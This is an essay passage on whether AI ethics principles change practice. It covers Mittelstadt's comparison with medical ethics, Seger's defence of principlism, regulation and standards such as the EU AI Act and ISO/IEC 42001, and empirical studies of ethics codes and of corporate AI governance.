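Many AI principles, such as doing no harm and respecting people's autonomy, resemble those of medical ethics. In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued that this resemblance is misleading, because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

1. Doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a duty to put the patient first. A developer works for a company whose interests may differ from those of the people its system affects.
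2. Medicine has a long professional history, which has given doctors detailed norms about what good conduct looks like. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no single profession.
3. Medicine has proven ways to turn principles into practice, such as ethics committees and professional guidance.
4. Doctors who break the rules can lose their licence or face a lawsuit. AI developers seldom face anything comparable.

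Mittelstadt therefore warned against treating agreement on principles as agreement on what to do. Among other things, he suggested licensing the developers of high-risk AI and paying more attention to the ethics of organisations, since an individual engineer often can't change a company's product.

Principles may also influence people less directly. Elizabeth Seger's *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022) largely accepts that they are hard to translate into design rules, but argues that their main value is their influence on the culture of AI development, including what researchers and companies come to expect of one another. This is plausible, and it fits how quickly words such as "transparency" spread, but it is very hard to test because a change in culture could have many other causes.

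Another reply is that some of the gaps have narrowed since 2019. The EU's AI Act provides for fines, so some developers are now legally accountable, though only for what the law covers. There are also more methods, such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard under which an organisation can have its management of AI audited and certified. However, Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025) say in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* that the standard assumes abilities that a loosely organised company may not have.

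The first gap is the hardest to close. A law can punish a developer for harming people, but that is weaker than a duty to put them first. Mittelstadt's comparison is a strong criticism of principles for developers, but it has less bearing on the OECD's five recommendations to governments. Governments can carry those out by passing laws or funding research, without help from a profession.

### Do people act on them?

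In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, affects developers' decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short descriptions of ethical problems at work and asked them what they would do. They told some participants to consider the code, compared their answers with those of a control group, and observed no effect.

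The experiment tested one brief reminder of one general code and measured what people said they would do. That is too little to support Hagendorff's conclusion, in his review of AI guidelines, that such codes have almost no effect on professionals. A code might work better if a company trained its staff in it for months or promoted people who followed it. It might also work worse than the experiment suggests, because a developer with a deadline and an impatient manager has more reason to ignore a code than someone filling in a survey. Still, the result gives good reason to doubt that publishing a list of principles is enough to change conduct.

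A later study suggests what else is needed. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues spent a year, from June 2024, studying a multinational with more than 50 business units. The paper doesn't name the company, but five of the nine authors work for the luxury-goods group LVMH. The company's charter committed every unit to principles such as explainability, fairness and privacy, but the company left each unit to work out how to comply.

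The researchers interviewed staff, collected written answers and read internal documents about selected AI systems, including product recommendation and sales forecasting systems. They found that units interpreted the charter differently, struggled to turn it into working procedures, and were inconsistent about who was responsible for risks. The head office was still developing a way to check compliance.

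The study covered one company, which chose the systems to be examined and helped write the paper, so it may not be typical. If anything, it had advantages that governments lack. Its units shared an owner and a charter, and had developed over half of their AI systems jointly with the group. The researchers recommend common minimum standards, a central advisory team, and local freedom over the rest. A company's head office can impose minimum standards on units that resist, but the OECD and UNESCO have to persuade each government to adopt them.
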